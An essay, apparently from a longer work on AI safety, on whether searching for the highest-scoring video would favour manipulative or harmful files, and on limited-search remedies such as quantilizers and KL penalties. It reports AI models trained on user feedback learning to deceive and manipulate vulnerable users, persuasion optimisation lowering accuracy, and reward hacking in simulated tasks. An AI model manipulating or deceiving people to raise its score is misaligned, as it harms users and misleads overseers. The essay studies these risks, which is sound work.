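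The evidence that video files can manipulate or harm viewers is strongest for seizures, because one broadcast caused hundreds of them. Large randomised experiments on persuasion are the next strongest evidence, followed by live tests of generated advertisements. Experiments with simulated users, predicted brain activity and altered pictures are weaker evidence, because they are less like a real viewer giving a real video an undeserved score.

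### What each measure rewards

Suppose the score is a rating from 0 to 10 that the viewer gives after the film. The film can raise the rating by being enjoyable, but also by influencing the viewer's choice in other ways. It could praise the viewer's taste, claim that the director will lose her job without full marks, or hint that low ratings have consequences.

A score based on minutes watched rewards any file that stops the viewer from leaving, even if the viewer resents every minute. Real platforms face the same problem. Chebrolu (2026) points out in *Engagement Optimization in Large-Scale Video Platforms* that platforms rely on signals such as clicks, watch time and completion rates because they don't observe satisfaction directly.

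A score can also depend on what the viewer does later. Suppose a health agency scores films by how few cigarettes the viewer smokes in the following month. One film could score well by clearly explaining the risks of smoking. Another could get a perfect score by driving the viewer to self-injury that puts them in a hospital that bans smoking for the whole month.

An outcome score treats these two films alike because it includes nothing that happens between the film and the outcome. Let y(x) be the outcome after the viewer watches file x, and let g be the rule that turns outcomes into scores. Then

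U(x) = g(y(x)).

Two files that lead to the same y get the same score, even if one informed the viewer and the other caused a breakdown. An injury lowers the score only if it makes y worse. But the search returns a harmful file only if that file scores higher than every harmless one or wins a tie.

The owners could subtract a penalty for manipulation, but they would have to measure it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes manipulation, which bypasses or weakens people's capacity to reason, from rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that people can examine for themselves. Sales records won't show whether a film persuaded a viewer to buy a product or manipulated them into buying it.

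### Flashing images

The clearest case of a video harming its viewers is a 1997 episode of the Japanese cartoon series *Pokémon*. For four to six seconds, depending on the account, the picture flashed between red and blue about 12 times a second. *Electroclinical characteristics of photosensitive epilepsy* reports that 685 children had seizures. *Stroboscopic light stimulation safety within and beyond laboratory settings* more cautiously reports seizures and other symptoms in many viewers. According to *Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings*, 76% of the seizures that brought people to hospital were their first, so most of these viewers had no reason to think they were at risk.

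Photosensitive people have unusually excitable brains, and a seizure begins when a picture stimulates a large enough group of neurons in the visual cortex. The viewer doesn't have to believe or want anything, so the broadcast is direct evidence that a video can bypass a person's judgement.

Flashing video can trigger seizures in only a small minority of people. *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* cites a common estimate that one person in 4,000 has photosensitive epilepsy. Estimates of how many people have an abnormal brain response to flashing lights range from 0.3% to 8%, but most people with this response never have a seizure from the lights. Photosensitivity is most common between the ages of 8 and 25.

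Such a file can also be very simple. A sequence that alternates two plain coloured frames takes up a few kilobytes at most, so an enormous number of ten-megabyte files contain one.

But a seizure seldom raises a score, since the viewer is unlikely to give a high rating or buy anything. It could add to minutes watched if the file repeats and nobody turns it off, but a frozen player would do the same without hurting anyone. The broadcast is therefore much stronger evidence that harmful files exist than that they get the highest score.

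Broadcasting guidelines written after 1997 have been a fairly effective defence. They restrict flashes that occur more than three times a second and fill more than a quarter of the screen. *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children* reports that seizures attributed to Japanese television fell after the guidelines were introduced. A program can check a file for such flashes without playing it to anyone.

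### How far machines can persuade people

The best measurements of machine persuasion come from written conversations, not videos. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had language models argue for political positions with 76,977 British adults, who rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

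Part of the experiment was a best-of-N search for persuasiveness. At each turn, a model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a reward model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations selected the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. Choosing from 12 candidates is about 3.6 bits of search per reply.

With open models, the selection moved opinions a further 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. With commercial models, it increased persuasion by an average of only 0.63 points. A different method, which trained the open models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations, made no clear difference to persuasion and raised accuracy by 4.89 percentage points. So training for persuasion doesn't always lower accuracy, but the method that made the models more persuasive here did.

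The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The researchers suspect that inaccuracy is a by-product of packing in as many claims as possible, since conversations with more claims changed more minds.

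An exhaustive search will choose false claims if they make a film even slightly more persuasive. If they add nothing, a film that makes only true claims can tie with one that makes false claims.

The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who started out opposed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But a film can't respond to its viewer, so the closest match to an 80-second film in these experiments is a single 200-word message, about as much as a narrator can say in that time. That message moved opinions by about 7 points.

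*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and could win cash prizes. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models did so by 4.6 points more. Of the people who initially disagreed, 48% ended up in support after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

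The AI models' advantage came mostly from the amount of text they wrote. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When an AI had to write at human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. This is evidence against the AI having a secret technique that works on nearly everyone. A film's narrator can't speak much faster than other people, so an AI's film might not have this advantage.

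### The measure decides which technique wins

The video that most changes viewers' opinions may be quite different from the one that most changes their behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in a first experiment and 19.7 in a second.

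The second experiment compared eight techniques. Giving people information about the issue changed their opinions the most but increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the techniques, including emotional appeals and asking for gradually larger commitments, increased signing the most, by 23.7 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signatures came mainly from people who did.

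Across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, effects on opinion and on signing had a correlation of 0.05. With so few combinations, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, so the two effects may still be moderately related. The reversal of the information technique is more revealing, because changing only the measure moved the technique from first place to last.

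Manipulative tactics don't reliably succeed, though. Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. In some conversations the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics, and in others it only had a hidden goal. The model changed people's beliefs and behavior, but how often it used manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict its success. Results also differed between subjects and countries. A search for the most effective film would therefore not always choose the most manipulative one, and the people running the search couldn't predict a film's effect by counting its manipulative tactics.

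### Learning which viewers to manipulate

A system that learns from approval can learn whom to manipulate. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes language models trained to earn approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. A random sample of conversations would probably have shown nothing wrong.

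The users were simulated, so the experiment is evidence about what training can find, not about how many real people are vulnerable. A chatbot can also adapt to each user, which a single video file can't do, though a platform could get a similar result by sending different files to different people.

Even a single file for all viewers can win by affecting very few of them, if the score has no ceiling. Suppose an honest film holds everyone for 80 seconds. Another film loses 98% of viewers after 10 seconds but keeps the other 2% watching it on repeat for ten hours. Its average is

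0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 36,000 ≈ 730 seconds,

about nine times as much as the honest film. An average rating is much harder to distort in this way. Raising the ratings of 2% of viewers from 0 to 10 would add only 0.2 points to the average.

### Videos made to earn clicks

Two large platforms have now trained systems to generate advertisements that people respond to. *AgenticGen* (Bu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes one from ByteDance, tested on TikTok. A language model chooses an advertising strategy and writes detailed instructions for a video generator and editing tools. To collect training data, the platform showed viewers groups of 12 videos for the same product, chosen at random, and counted the clicks. A reward model then learned from a million pairs, each containing the best and worst video in a group.

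Clicks are a noisy measure of a video's appeal. If all 12 videos had a true click rate of 1% and the platform showed each of them 1,000 times, the minimum the researchers required, the most-clicked video would typically get about 15 clicks and the least-clicked about 5 by luck alone. The reward model picked the better performer in only 61% of new pairs. Bu and colleagues attribute this partly to the model's lack of information about individual viewers, but chance differences in clicks probably contributed.

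Training still worked. In the live test, the click rate rose by 2.72%, and the share of clicks that led to a purchase or similar action rose by 2.63%. These are relative increases, so a click rate of 1% would have become about 1.03%.

The researchers expected some videos to earn clicks through clickbait or despite obvious defects, so they trained a second reward model on human judgements of quality and combined the two scores. They also trained one version of the system on the click-based score alone. The quality model scored this version's videos higher than the original system's in 51.7% of comparisons, so training for clicks hadn't lowered measured quality.

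This is evidence against a quick collapse like the one in the CORE experiment, but the quality model used in the test agreed with human judges on only about 70% of pairs. Its standards also included how well a video grabs attention, but not whether viewers were later glad they had clicked.

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation as Generation*, describe a similar system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform with more than 400 million daily users. It predicts what each viewer is interested in and generates advertisements to match. Responses such as clicks and purchases are the main reward. Quality and a match with the viewer's interests enter as limits, and the reward has the form

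response − λ × max(0, required quality − measured quality),

with a similar term for the viewer's interests. The number λ sets the size of the penalty and changes during training. Once a video meets the required quality, further improvements add nothing to the score. Training then favours whatever raises the response, provided that the quality score doesn't fall below the limit.

The full system raised advertising revenue by 1.87% compared with a strong recommender that chose among existing videos. About half of this gain came from a better way of describing videos and interests, which also helps when the platform only recommends existing videos. Generation and its associated training added roughly 1%. Meta's *2026: AI Drives Performance* reports that better ranking raised views of ordinary posts and videos on Facebook by 7%. Views and revenue are different measures, but nothing in these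 results suggests that generated video has already made ranking obsolete.

A feed made entirely of generated videos didn't hold people's attention for long either. OpenAI's Sora app went viral in late 2025, but OpenAI announced its closure in March 2026. IBTimes UK (2026) mentions slowing growth, and Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) cites the app's heavy use of computing power. The closure is only weak evidence against Karpathy's forecast about videos tuned for engagement, because people used Sora to make and share videos of their own choosing.

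### Videos made for a predicted brain response

Researchers have also begun to tune videos to predicted brain activity, without measuring anyone's brain during the search. Dang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Seeing to Remembering*, used a model that predicts activity in the cerebral cortex of someone watching a video. A simple formula then used the predicted activity in 200 regions to estimate how memorable the video would be. A language model used these estimates to rewrite the prompt for a video generator 20 times, and the program kept the video with the best combination of estimated memorability and fit to the original prompt.

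The average memorability score rose from 0.759 with the original prompts to 0.908. On a separate predictor that the search hadn't used, the score rose from 0.847 to 0.871. The two scales may not be comparable, but the smaller rise suggests that part of the first increase was due to error in the first score.

People did remember the videos better. Thirty viewers watched a long series of clips and pressed a key whenever one repeated. They recognised 85% of the tuned videos, compared with 77% of those from a leading commercial generator prompted to make memorable videos. The successful changes were ordinary film-making techniques, such as close-ups and sudden movement. In one example, a fox that leapt through snow in the original prompt plunges into it face first in the tuned version. Measured picture quality also rose slightly.

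In *NEvo*, Tang, Salehi and colleagues (2026) searched for two-second videos predicted to activate a chosen brain region as strongly as possible. Their evolutionary search combined and altered descriptions of subjects, lighting and movement, and tried about 600 candidates for each region. It found videos of faces for a region that responds to faces, and videos of landscapes or rooms for a region that responds to scenes. When the search had to start from a picture of two plasticine discs and maximise predicted activity in a region involved in social perception, the discs developed face-like features.

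Searching through prompts, one of the two methods Karpathy suggested, worked well here. When Tang and colleagues tried the other on video, using an established gradient-based method for still images, the results scored below the average real video.

Neither search produced noise or meaningless patterns when it targeted memorability or brain regions that recognise things, but the winners for early visual regions were repeated, colourful, high-contrast textures. The searches were small, and every candidate came from a generator that makes recognisable videos, so the results are a poor guide to what an exhaustive search would find. Tang and colleagues didn't show their videos to people, and they warn that the videos may reflect flaws in the prediction model as well as the brain's real preferences.

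### Pictures that people misperceive

Small changes to a picture can mislead people as well as networks, though usually much less. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found that alterations designed to fool a network also biased people's choices. A network may confidently classify an altered picture of an elephant as a clock, while a person still sees an elephant.

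Researchers found stronger effects by using networks trained to resist small alterations. Changes that fool these networks tend to involve features that people notice too. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) used such networks to design small changes to pictures that strongly disrupted what people reported seeing. Other changes led people to report a category the researchers had chosen. Changes of the same size designed with an ordinary network had little effect on people.

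The earlier paper *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that people agreed only weakly with fooled networks, often by making educated guesses from features such as colour. With controls for this and for the choice of pictures and answers, agreement fell almost to chance. This doesn't contradict the later result, because its stronger effects required a different kind of network.

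People also differ in what they see. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) generated pictures that people perceived differently and modeled these differences using a limited amount of data on their choices. A picture that misleads one viewer may therefore fail with another, but an exhaustive search aimed at one particular viewer would only have to find a picture that works on that person.

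In all these experiments, people identified still pictures. The results show that human perception has exploitable flaws, but not that a video could win the search by exploiting them, because mistaking one animal for another is different from giving a bad film a 10.

### If only ordinary manipulation is possible

No known video can reliably override a healthy adult's judgement. Flashing images affect a small minority, the persuasion experiments shifted average opinions modestly, and training on clicks raised responses by a few per cent. Hackenburg and colleagues add that they paid their participants, and that people may not sit through long political arguments in ordinary life. They also cite theories that there are firm psychological limits to how far anyone can be persuaded.

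The lack of a known example is only weak evidence that no mind-controlling video exists, because nobody could search very far with real viewers. If all eight billion people watched a new 80-second film every 80 seconds for 80 years, they would see about 2.5 × 10^17 films. That is a search of about 58 bits, compared with 80 million bits for the full list. A stronger search would need a model of the viewer, and its winner might exploit the model without affecting any person. But the limits of searching with real viewers are no evidence that such a video exists either. Researchers have built files that take control of software or earn absurd scores from neural networks, but they have built nothing comparable for healthy adults.

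Even if no such video exists, and the list contains only familiar kinds of flattery, pressure and compulsion, the argument's second premise can still hold. A plea for full marks at the end of an excellent film may add the fraction of a point that the film needs to win. Such a winner would resemble Armstrong's marketing worlds, and its viewer would still get an excellent film.

The loss can be larger when the score measures what viewers do after watching. Suppose a shop wants purchases that customers are glad they made, but scores films by total purchases. After the best honest film, 50% of viewers buy the product and none regret it. After a film that uses pressure, 55% buy it, but 15% of all viewers regret their purchase. Per hundred viewers, the honest film has U = V = 50, while the other has U = 55, V = 40 and E = 15. The search returns the second film because its score is 10% higher, even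 though its intended value is 20% lower.

The claim that the winner would injure the viewer or take control of their mind has much less support. It requires either an effect that nobody has demonstrated or a score that rises when the viewer is harmed, such as the number of cigarettes they smoke. An injured viewer would add less to most ratings and sales figures than a healthy one. The danger is greater when the score is minutes watched, because exhaustion and distress lower it only if they make the viewer stop watching.

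## Searching less hard or among fewer files

The argument that the highest-scoring file is an exploit applies to very strong searches over very rich spaces. A smaller search can often use the same score safely. In an online discussion of AI design, one participant imagined choosing the childminder with the highest ratio of quality to cost. This is probably fine for choosing among 20 local childminders, but it is dangerous for choosing among all possible arrangements of matter in eight cubic metres, because almost none of them resemble the people the formula was meant to compare.

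Measured in bits, these searches differ widely in strength. Picking the best of 20 candidates is a search of about 4 bits, the best of 1,000 about 10, and the best of a billion about 30. An exhaustive search of the ten-megabyte files is 80 million bits, and the search of the room would need many times 6 × 10^23 bits.

The participant was criticising a proposal to run a powerful search and correct for its errors. The proposal's defender replied that the correction grows with the strength of the search. The machine would subtract a margin from each candidate's score according to how uncertain that score was. If errors follow a bell curve, the largest of 20 is typically about 1.9 standard deviations above the average, so a margin of about that size would be enough. For the full list of files, the margin would be about 10,500 standard deviations. Almost no unfamiliar file could win after that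 deduction, so the machine would in effect be limited to files it could score with near certainty.

### What a number of bits measures

*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) defines search strength more generally, by the share of all possibilities that are at least as good as the result. The strength in bits is the base-2 logarithm of one divided by that share. If one file in a million scores at least as high as the winner, the search had a strength of about 20 bits. The best of N random candidates is usually near the top 1/N of all possibilities, so a search that picks it has a strength of roughly the base-2 logarithm of N.

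Suppose an exploit works only if 800 particular bits have the right values. That is slightly more than the 664 bits in the 83-byte video that makes an FFmpeg decoder write outside its memory. A random file has all 800 bits right with probability 2^−800. If a billion computers had each scored a billion random files a second since the beginning of the universe, they would have covered about 2^118 files, with a chance of about 2^−682 of finding the exploit. A million different exploits of this size would raise that chance only to about 2^−662.

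Blind sampling wouldn't find a good film either, since a good film probably needs far more than 800 bits. A useful search must draw from a base distribution that favours real videos, and the risk then depends on how often that distribution produces exploits. Among videos that people filmed and saved with ordinary software, attacks on the decoder are very rare, but manipulative films are much more common than among random bits.

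A search that uses feedback can find a rare file after relatively few tries. Suppose the score rises slightly for each of the 800 bits that is right. A program can flip the bits one at a time, keep every flip that raises the score, and finish after 800 flips. The file it finds is still just as rare, so this counts as a search of at least 800 bits. Yudkowsky remarks in the comments that one kind of search may get stuck where another succeeds immediately. Gradients are even faster because they show how to change every value at once. Someone who reads the decoder's code may not need feedback from the score at all. Anthropic's model found a flaw in FFmpeg that random testing with millions of files had missed. The number of candidates a machine has tried therefore reliably limits its strength only if it samples blindly.

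Searching fewer files doesn't necessarily help. There are only 2^664 files of 83 bytes, but they include the FFmpeg exploit and hardly anything worth watching. If exploits need fewer bits than good films, lowering the limit on file size excludes the good films before it excludes the exploits.

### Accepting a file that is good enough

Armstrong, who described the siren worlds, proposed several weaker searches. One is satisficing, which means accepting any candidate that meets a set standard. The inspectors would decide which worlds are acceptable and pick one at random. He expected worlds that are simply acceptable to far outnumber siren and marketing worlds, so a random choice would probably give a good one.

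A commenter suggested stopping at the first acceptable world. If the search goes through the worlds in random order, this is as safe as choosing at random among all the acceptable ones, and it doesn't require finding the rest. If the search goes through the files in numerical order, the first acceptable one might be very unusual.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies a similar rule for an agent whose reward signal is wrong in a few situations. The agent explores every situation, picks one at random from those where the observed reward reached a threshold, and stays there. If 500 situations reach the threshold and the signal is wrong in five of them, the agent has a 1% chance of settling in one of those five. An agent that went to the situation with the highest observed reward might settle in one of them every time.

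This protection depends on good candidates outnumbering bad ones, which may not be true of the full list of files. The earlier calculation about files tied at 10 also applies to files above a threshold. If exploits fix far fewer bits than good videos do, a file picked at random from those above the threshold is almost certainly an exploit. Satisficing therefore also needs a base distribution that favours ordinary videos.

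Even then, the threshold can be too high. Suppose one file in a billion is an exploit that scores 9.8, and honest videos become rarer as the threshold rises:

| Lowest acceptable score | Honest videos that reach it | Average number of files drawn | Chance of accepting an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 in a thousand | 1,000 | 0.0001% |
| 9 | 1 in a million | 1 million | 0.1% |
| 9.5 | 1 in a billion | 500 million | 50% |
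| 9.7 | 1 in a trillion | 1 billion | 99.9% |

The owners would see higher scores at every step, with no sign that the search was now selecting exploits. A threshold relative to the best score is even riskier when the score has no upper limit. If a file that freezes the player is credited with a week of watch time, a rule that accepts any file scoring within 10% of the best will accept only files of that kind.

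Armstrong also considered picking the best of a small random sample. The best of a thousand random worlds is very unlikely to be a siren world, but it is also unlikely to be any good. He guessed that finding good worlds would take a sample of at least a trillion. A larger sample raises both the likely quality of the winner and the chance that it is a siren world.

To get around this, he proposed letting people narrow the options. If humanity faced 25 important yes-or-no decisions, there would be 2^25, or about 33 million, possible futures. With so few futures, there probably wouldn't be a marketing world among them, and they would be much more likely to include an acceptable world than 33 million random worlds would. A film studio could similarly list 25 editing decisions, such as whether to use a narrator, and score all 33 million versions. Every version would be a playable film, because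 people had designed the options.

Armstrong adds the crucial condition that none of the decisions may switch on a machine that itself searches for whatever impresses the inspectors. For the studio, this would exclude an option such as "let a program re-edit the film for the highest predicted rating". The other options could still cause trouble. If a flaw in the scoring model affected one version in a million, it would affect about 34 of the versions.

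### Quantilizers

A rule that accepts any file scoring above 8 still allows the search to return the highest-scoring file. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, presented at a conference in 2016, avoids this by fixing the probability of each choice. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction, here called q. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it approaches a search for the maximum. *Embedded Agency* compares the idea to choosing from a large heap of apples, one of them rotten. A random choice is probably safe, but someone who picks as selectively as possible may be left with only bad apples.

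The safety guarantee has a short proof. Let D(x) be the probability of file x in the base distribution. The quantilizer multiplies the probability of each file in the top fraction by at most 1/q, and gives every other file a probability of zero. Its own probability Q(x) is therefore never more than D(x)/q. If h(x) is the harm that file x does, and h(x) is never negative, then

average harm = Σ Q(x)h(x) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(x)h(x).

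The last sum is the average harm of the base distribution. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore does, on average, at most 10 times the harm of a random draw from that distribution, and one with q = 0.01 does at most 100 times the harm.

For example, suppose one file in a million is harmful and q is 0.001. The owners could draw a million files, keep the thousand with the highest scores and return one of those at random. A million draws contain one harmful file on average, so even if harmful files always made the top thousand, the chance of returning one would be one in a thousand. If harmful files outscored all the others, a machine that returned the top scorer of the million would return a harmful file about 63% of the time. One in a thousand is still a high risk for a large platform. If it drew a new film for each of a million viewers, it could expect up to 1,000 harmful ones.

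Best-of-N has a similar guarantee, because it makes no file more than N times as likely as in the base distribution. In this example, the best of 1,000 therefore also has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of being harmful. But the quantilizer gets higher scores for the same guarantee, with an average percentile of 99.95 compared with 99.90 for best-of-1,000. Taylor proved that no other rule with the same limit on harm does better.

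Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, turns the bound into a guarantee about intended value. If the evaluator never underrates a file, and overrates files in the base distribution by k points on average, then

average V ≥ average U − k/q.

Suppose k is 0.01, and the top 10%, 1% and 0.1% of files have average scores of 7, 8 and 8.6. The guaranteed values are then 6.9, 7 and −1.4, so choosing from the top 1% gives the best guarantee. The guarantee for the top 0.1% is worthless. Those films might still be good, but the proof doesn't rule out that they are terrible.

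If the evaluator can underrate a file by up to c points, the guarantee falls by a further c(1 − q)/q. With q = 0.01, a c of 0.01 lowers it by about one more point. If there is no limit on underrating, the guarantee disappears, because large underratings of low-scoring files can offset equally large overratings at the top when someone checks the average. In that case, only imitating the base distribution has a guarantee. Carey's forum post *When to use quantilization* suggests that unlimited underrating is the realistic assumption for a fully general autonomous AI, whose actions may have complicated effects long afterwards.

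Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. A hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, though the real aim was to keep hopping and travel forward. A car earned points for being far to the right, though the aim was to reach the finish quickly. In a pinball game, trapping the ball between two bumpers earned endless points. The quantilizers learned from the highest-scoring human demonstrations, while ordinary learning agents maximised the flawed score.

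The ordinary agents exploited the score in all three tasks and did badly at the real aim. The quantilizers did better, but mostly did not beat a program that imitated all the demonstrations. Only the hopping-robot quantilizer that learned from the top 1% clearly improved on imitation. In the car and pinball tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, though pinball was the one task where the theory gave a guarantee. A shortage of data may have contributed, since there were only 380 pinball demonstrations and the top 1% would be about four games.

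Quantilizers also work poorly when they make repeated choices, as MIRI notes. Suppose a machine builds an 80-second film from eight ten-second scenes and picks each scene from the top 10% of its options. A particular sequence of eight scenes can be up to 100 million times as likely as in the base distribution. If the harm comes from the combination of scenes, a base rate of one in a million for that combination gives no protection. To keep the original bound, the machine has to pick from the top 10% of whole films.

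### Penalties for straying from the base distribution

Engineers who train generators usually limit the search with a penalty instead of a strict cut-off. They maximise

average score − β × KL divergence,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. KL divergence is the average, over the generator's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the known solution to this problem. It multiplies each file's base probability by e^(U/β) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

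As the penalty weakens, an exploit can suddenly come to dominate. Suppose one file in a million is an exploit that scores 10, and every other file scores 7. The solution produces the exploit about 0.04% of the time with β = 0.5, about 77% of the time with β = 0.2, and almost always with β = 0.1.

Best-of-N has no explicit penalty, but its distance from the base distribution is easy to calculate if no two candidates tie. The winner's percentile u, written as a number from 0 to 1, has a probability density of Nu^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of this density over the winners gives a KL divergence of

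log N − (N − 1)/N,

in nats when the logarithm is natural. This is about 5.9 nats (8.5 bits) for N = 1,000 and 19.7 nats (28.5 bits) for a billion. For large N, the result is about 1.4 bits less than the base-2 logarithm of N, because the winner's rank varies and often falls below the top 1/N.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is only an upper bound for language models, though many researchers had treated it as exact. Their simplest counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However many candidates it produces, the result stays within 0.69 nats of the base distribution, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when every output is so improbable that the same one rarely appears twice. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the bound to other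 measures of divergence, and Beirami and colleagues note that the bound also covers continuous outputs, such as images from diffusion models.

Two systems with the same KL divergence from the base distribution can carry very different risks. Suppose a generator returns the 800-bit exploit 1% of the time and otherwise draws from the base distribution of random files. Its KL divergence is only about 5.5 nats, less than that of best-of-1,000, but best-of-1,000 would return the exploit with a probability of at most about 2^−790. A limit on KL divergence restricts the average change in probability, so it permits an enormous increase for a few files. A quantilizer limits the increase for each file separately. Kwa and colleagues proved that heavy-tailed errors make this weakness of KL limits much worse.

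Some penalties still let the system choose the same action every time. Carey's forum post considers an agent that scores each action, subtracts a penalty if the action is improbable, and takes the action with the best total. Such an agent tends to choose one action with 100% probability, however small that action's base probability was, and the possible loss has no limit.

### What a limited search can't provide

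All these methods depend on the base distribution for their safety. *Embedded Agency* raises the questions of where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its average error or choose an acceptable risk. Videos on a large platform are an obvious candidate, but their makers have already been competing for clicks and watch time. If 1% of the videos are manipulative and these have the highest scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will return only manipulative videos. The guarantee still holds, but it caps the probability of a manipulative video at 100 times 1%, which is 100%.

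Reviewers could check the base rate by watching random films, but to be 95% confident that fewer than one in a million is harmful, they would have to watch about three million without finding a harmful one. At 80 seconds each, that is more than seven years of continuous viewing. They would also miss any harm they couldn't recognise.

Demanding goals make the risk harder to limit. If only one film in a trillion is good enough, q has to be about 10^−12. Keeping the risk below one in a thousand then requires a base rate of harm below 10^−15, which nobody could confirm by watching samples. Each extra bit also doubles the number of candidates to search. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) concludes that quantilizing gains few bits for a lot of compute and may not be competitive with building a larger model.

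A better base distribution requires less selection. If skilled directors make a good enough film one time in ten, the search needs only about 3 bits. But a more capable source can also be more dangerous. Jermyn considers language models that imitate a good person describing how to do a task. Stronger selection reaches less likely authors, which might include a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant and well-meaning biologist. A commenter replied that quantilizers are supposed to be safer than a search without a generator, not safer than the generator itself, in cases where the generator is safe and the task needs little filtering. Video production may often be such a case, since people already make good films without searching through billions of them.

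The owners may also face competitors who search harder. In a debate about machines that search every possible plan, one participant argued that an AI designed to find the maximum would beat an equally capable and well-funded one not designed to. Another replied that such a search wastes effort because the machine has to protect its own evaluation from the exploits it is searching for.

Whether a video platform earns more by limiting its search depends on whether the exploits work on viewers or only on its prediction model. A platform gains nothing from a film that fools the model if viewers switch it off after a second, so a weaker search could well earn more. A film that keeps people watching brings in advertising money even if they later regret the time. In that case, a platform that limits its search will lose viewers to one that doesn't, unless the same limit applies to both.

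## Systems that make videos without maximising a score

A video generator can make a good film without comparing it with others. Best-of-N and quantilizers search less hard than a full maximiser, but they still score candidates and favour the high scorers. A generator that only imitates its training videos doesn't score candidates, so the evaluator's mistakes give an exploit file no advantage. Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argue that even an AI agent that plans what to make can avoid searching for the evaluator's mistakes if it aims to make a good film rather than to get a good rating.

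### How a diffusion generator draws a sample

Wan2.1, the generator in the CORE experiment, is a diffusion model. Engineers train such a model by adding random noise to real videos and having the network guess the original:

noisy video = clean video + σ × random noise,

where σ sets the amount of noise. Training reduces the average squared difference between the guess and the clean video. Many clean videos could have produced the same noisy one, and the best guess by this measure is their average, weighted by how probable each of them is.

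To make a new video, the program starts with pure noise, has the network guess a clean video, and moves a small part of the way towards the guess. It repeats this until no noise is left.

Suppose a video is just one number, its brightness, which is +1 for the 70% of training videos shot by day and −1 for the 30% shot at night. When the noise is high, the best guess is about 0.4, a grey found in no training video. Once the noise level σ has fallen to 0.5, the best guess is about 0.98 if the current value is 0.5, and about −0.92 if it is −0.5. So the random noise determines whether the result is a day or night scene. If the network's guesses are perfect and the steps are small enough, 30% of the results are night scenes, as in the training data, whereas a search for the most probable brightness would always return a day scene.

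Training minimises the network's error in filling in missing detail. That error isn't a score for finished videos, and the program that makes a video doesn't search for the file that maximises or minimises any score.

Even the most probable file would be an odd thing to ask for, because it can differ greatly from a typical one. Suppose a film has 1,000 shots, each with a 60% chance of being in daylight, independently of the rest. The most probable film is all daylight, but a sampler would produce it about once in 10^222 films. Nearly every film it produces has roughly 600 daylight shots. One participant in an online debate similarly argued that the most probable essay is probably a single word or, after a correction for length, one word repeated to the end.

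### A typical well-liked video

Someone who wants a video that people like can ask for two different things. One is a random draw from the videos that people like. By Bayes' rule, the probability of drawing file x is then

P(x | liked) = P(x) × P(liked | x) / P(liked),

where P(x) is the file's probability in the base distribution. The other is the file with the highest P(liked | x), the predicted chance that a viewer likes it. The second request ignores P(x) entirely.

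For example, suppose one file in a million is an exploit that the model predicts everyone will like, and it predicts that viewers will like 10% of videos overall. A random draw from the videos predicted to be liked returns an exploit about once in 100,000 attempts. A search for the file with the highest predicted score returns an exploit every time, unless an ordinary file ties with it.

Since P(liked | x) can't exceed 1, the first request makes no file more than 1/P(liked) times as likely as before. A quantilizer gives the same guarantee, which weakens in the same way as the request becomes more demanding. The generator's training data may also contain few or no videos that meet a very high standard, in which case the output depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

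Engineers often want a stronger effect than Bayes' rule gives, so they turn up the influence of the prediction. Roughly speaking, the generator then draws files in proportion to

P(x) × P(liked | x)^w,

where w is the strength of this guidance. Real generators only approximate the formula. It is the solution for a KL penalty from the previous section, with the logarithm of the predicted liking as the score and w equal to 1/β.

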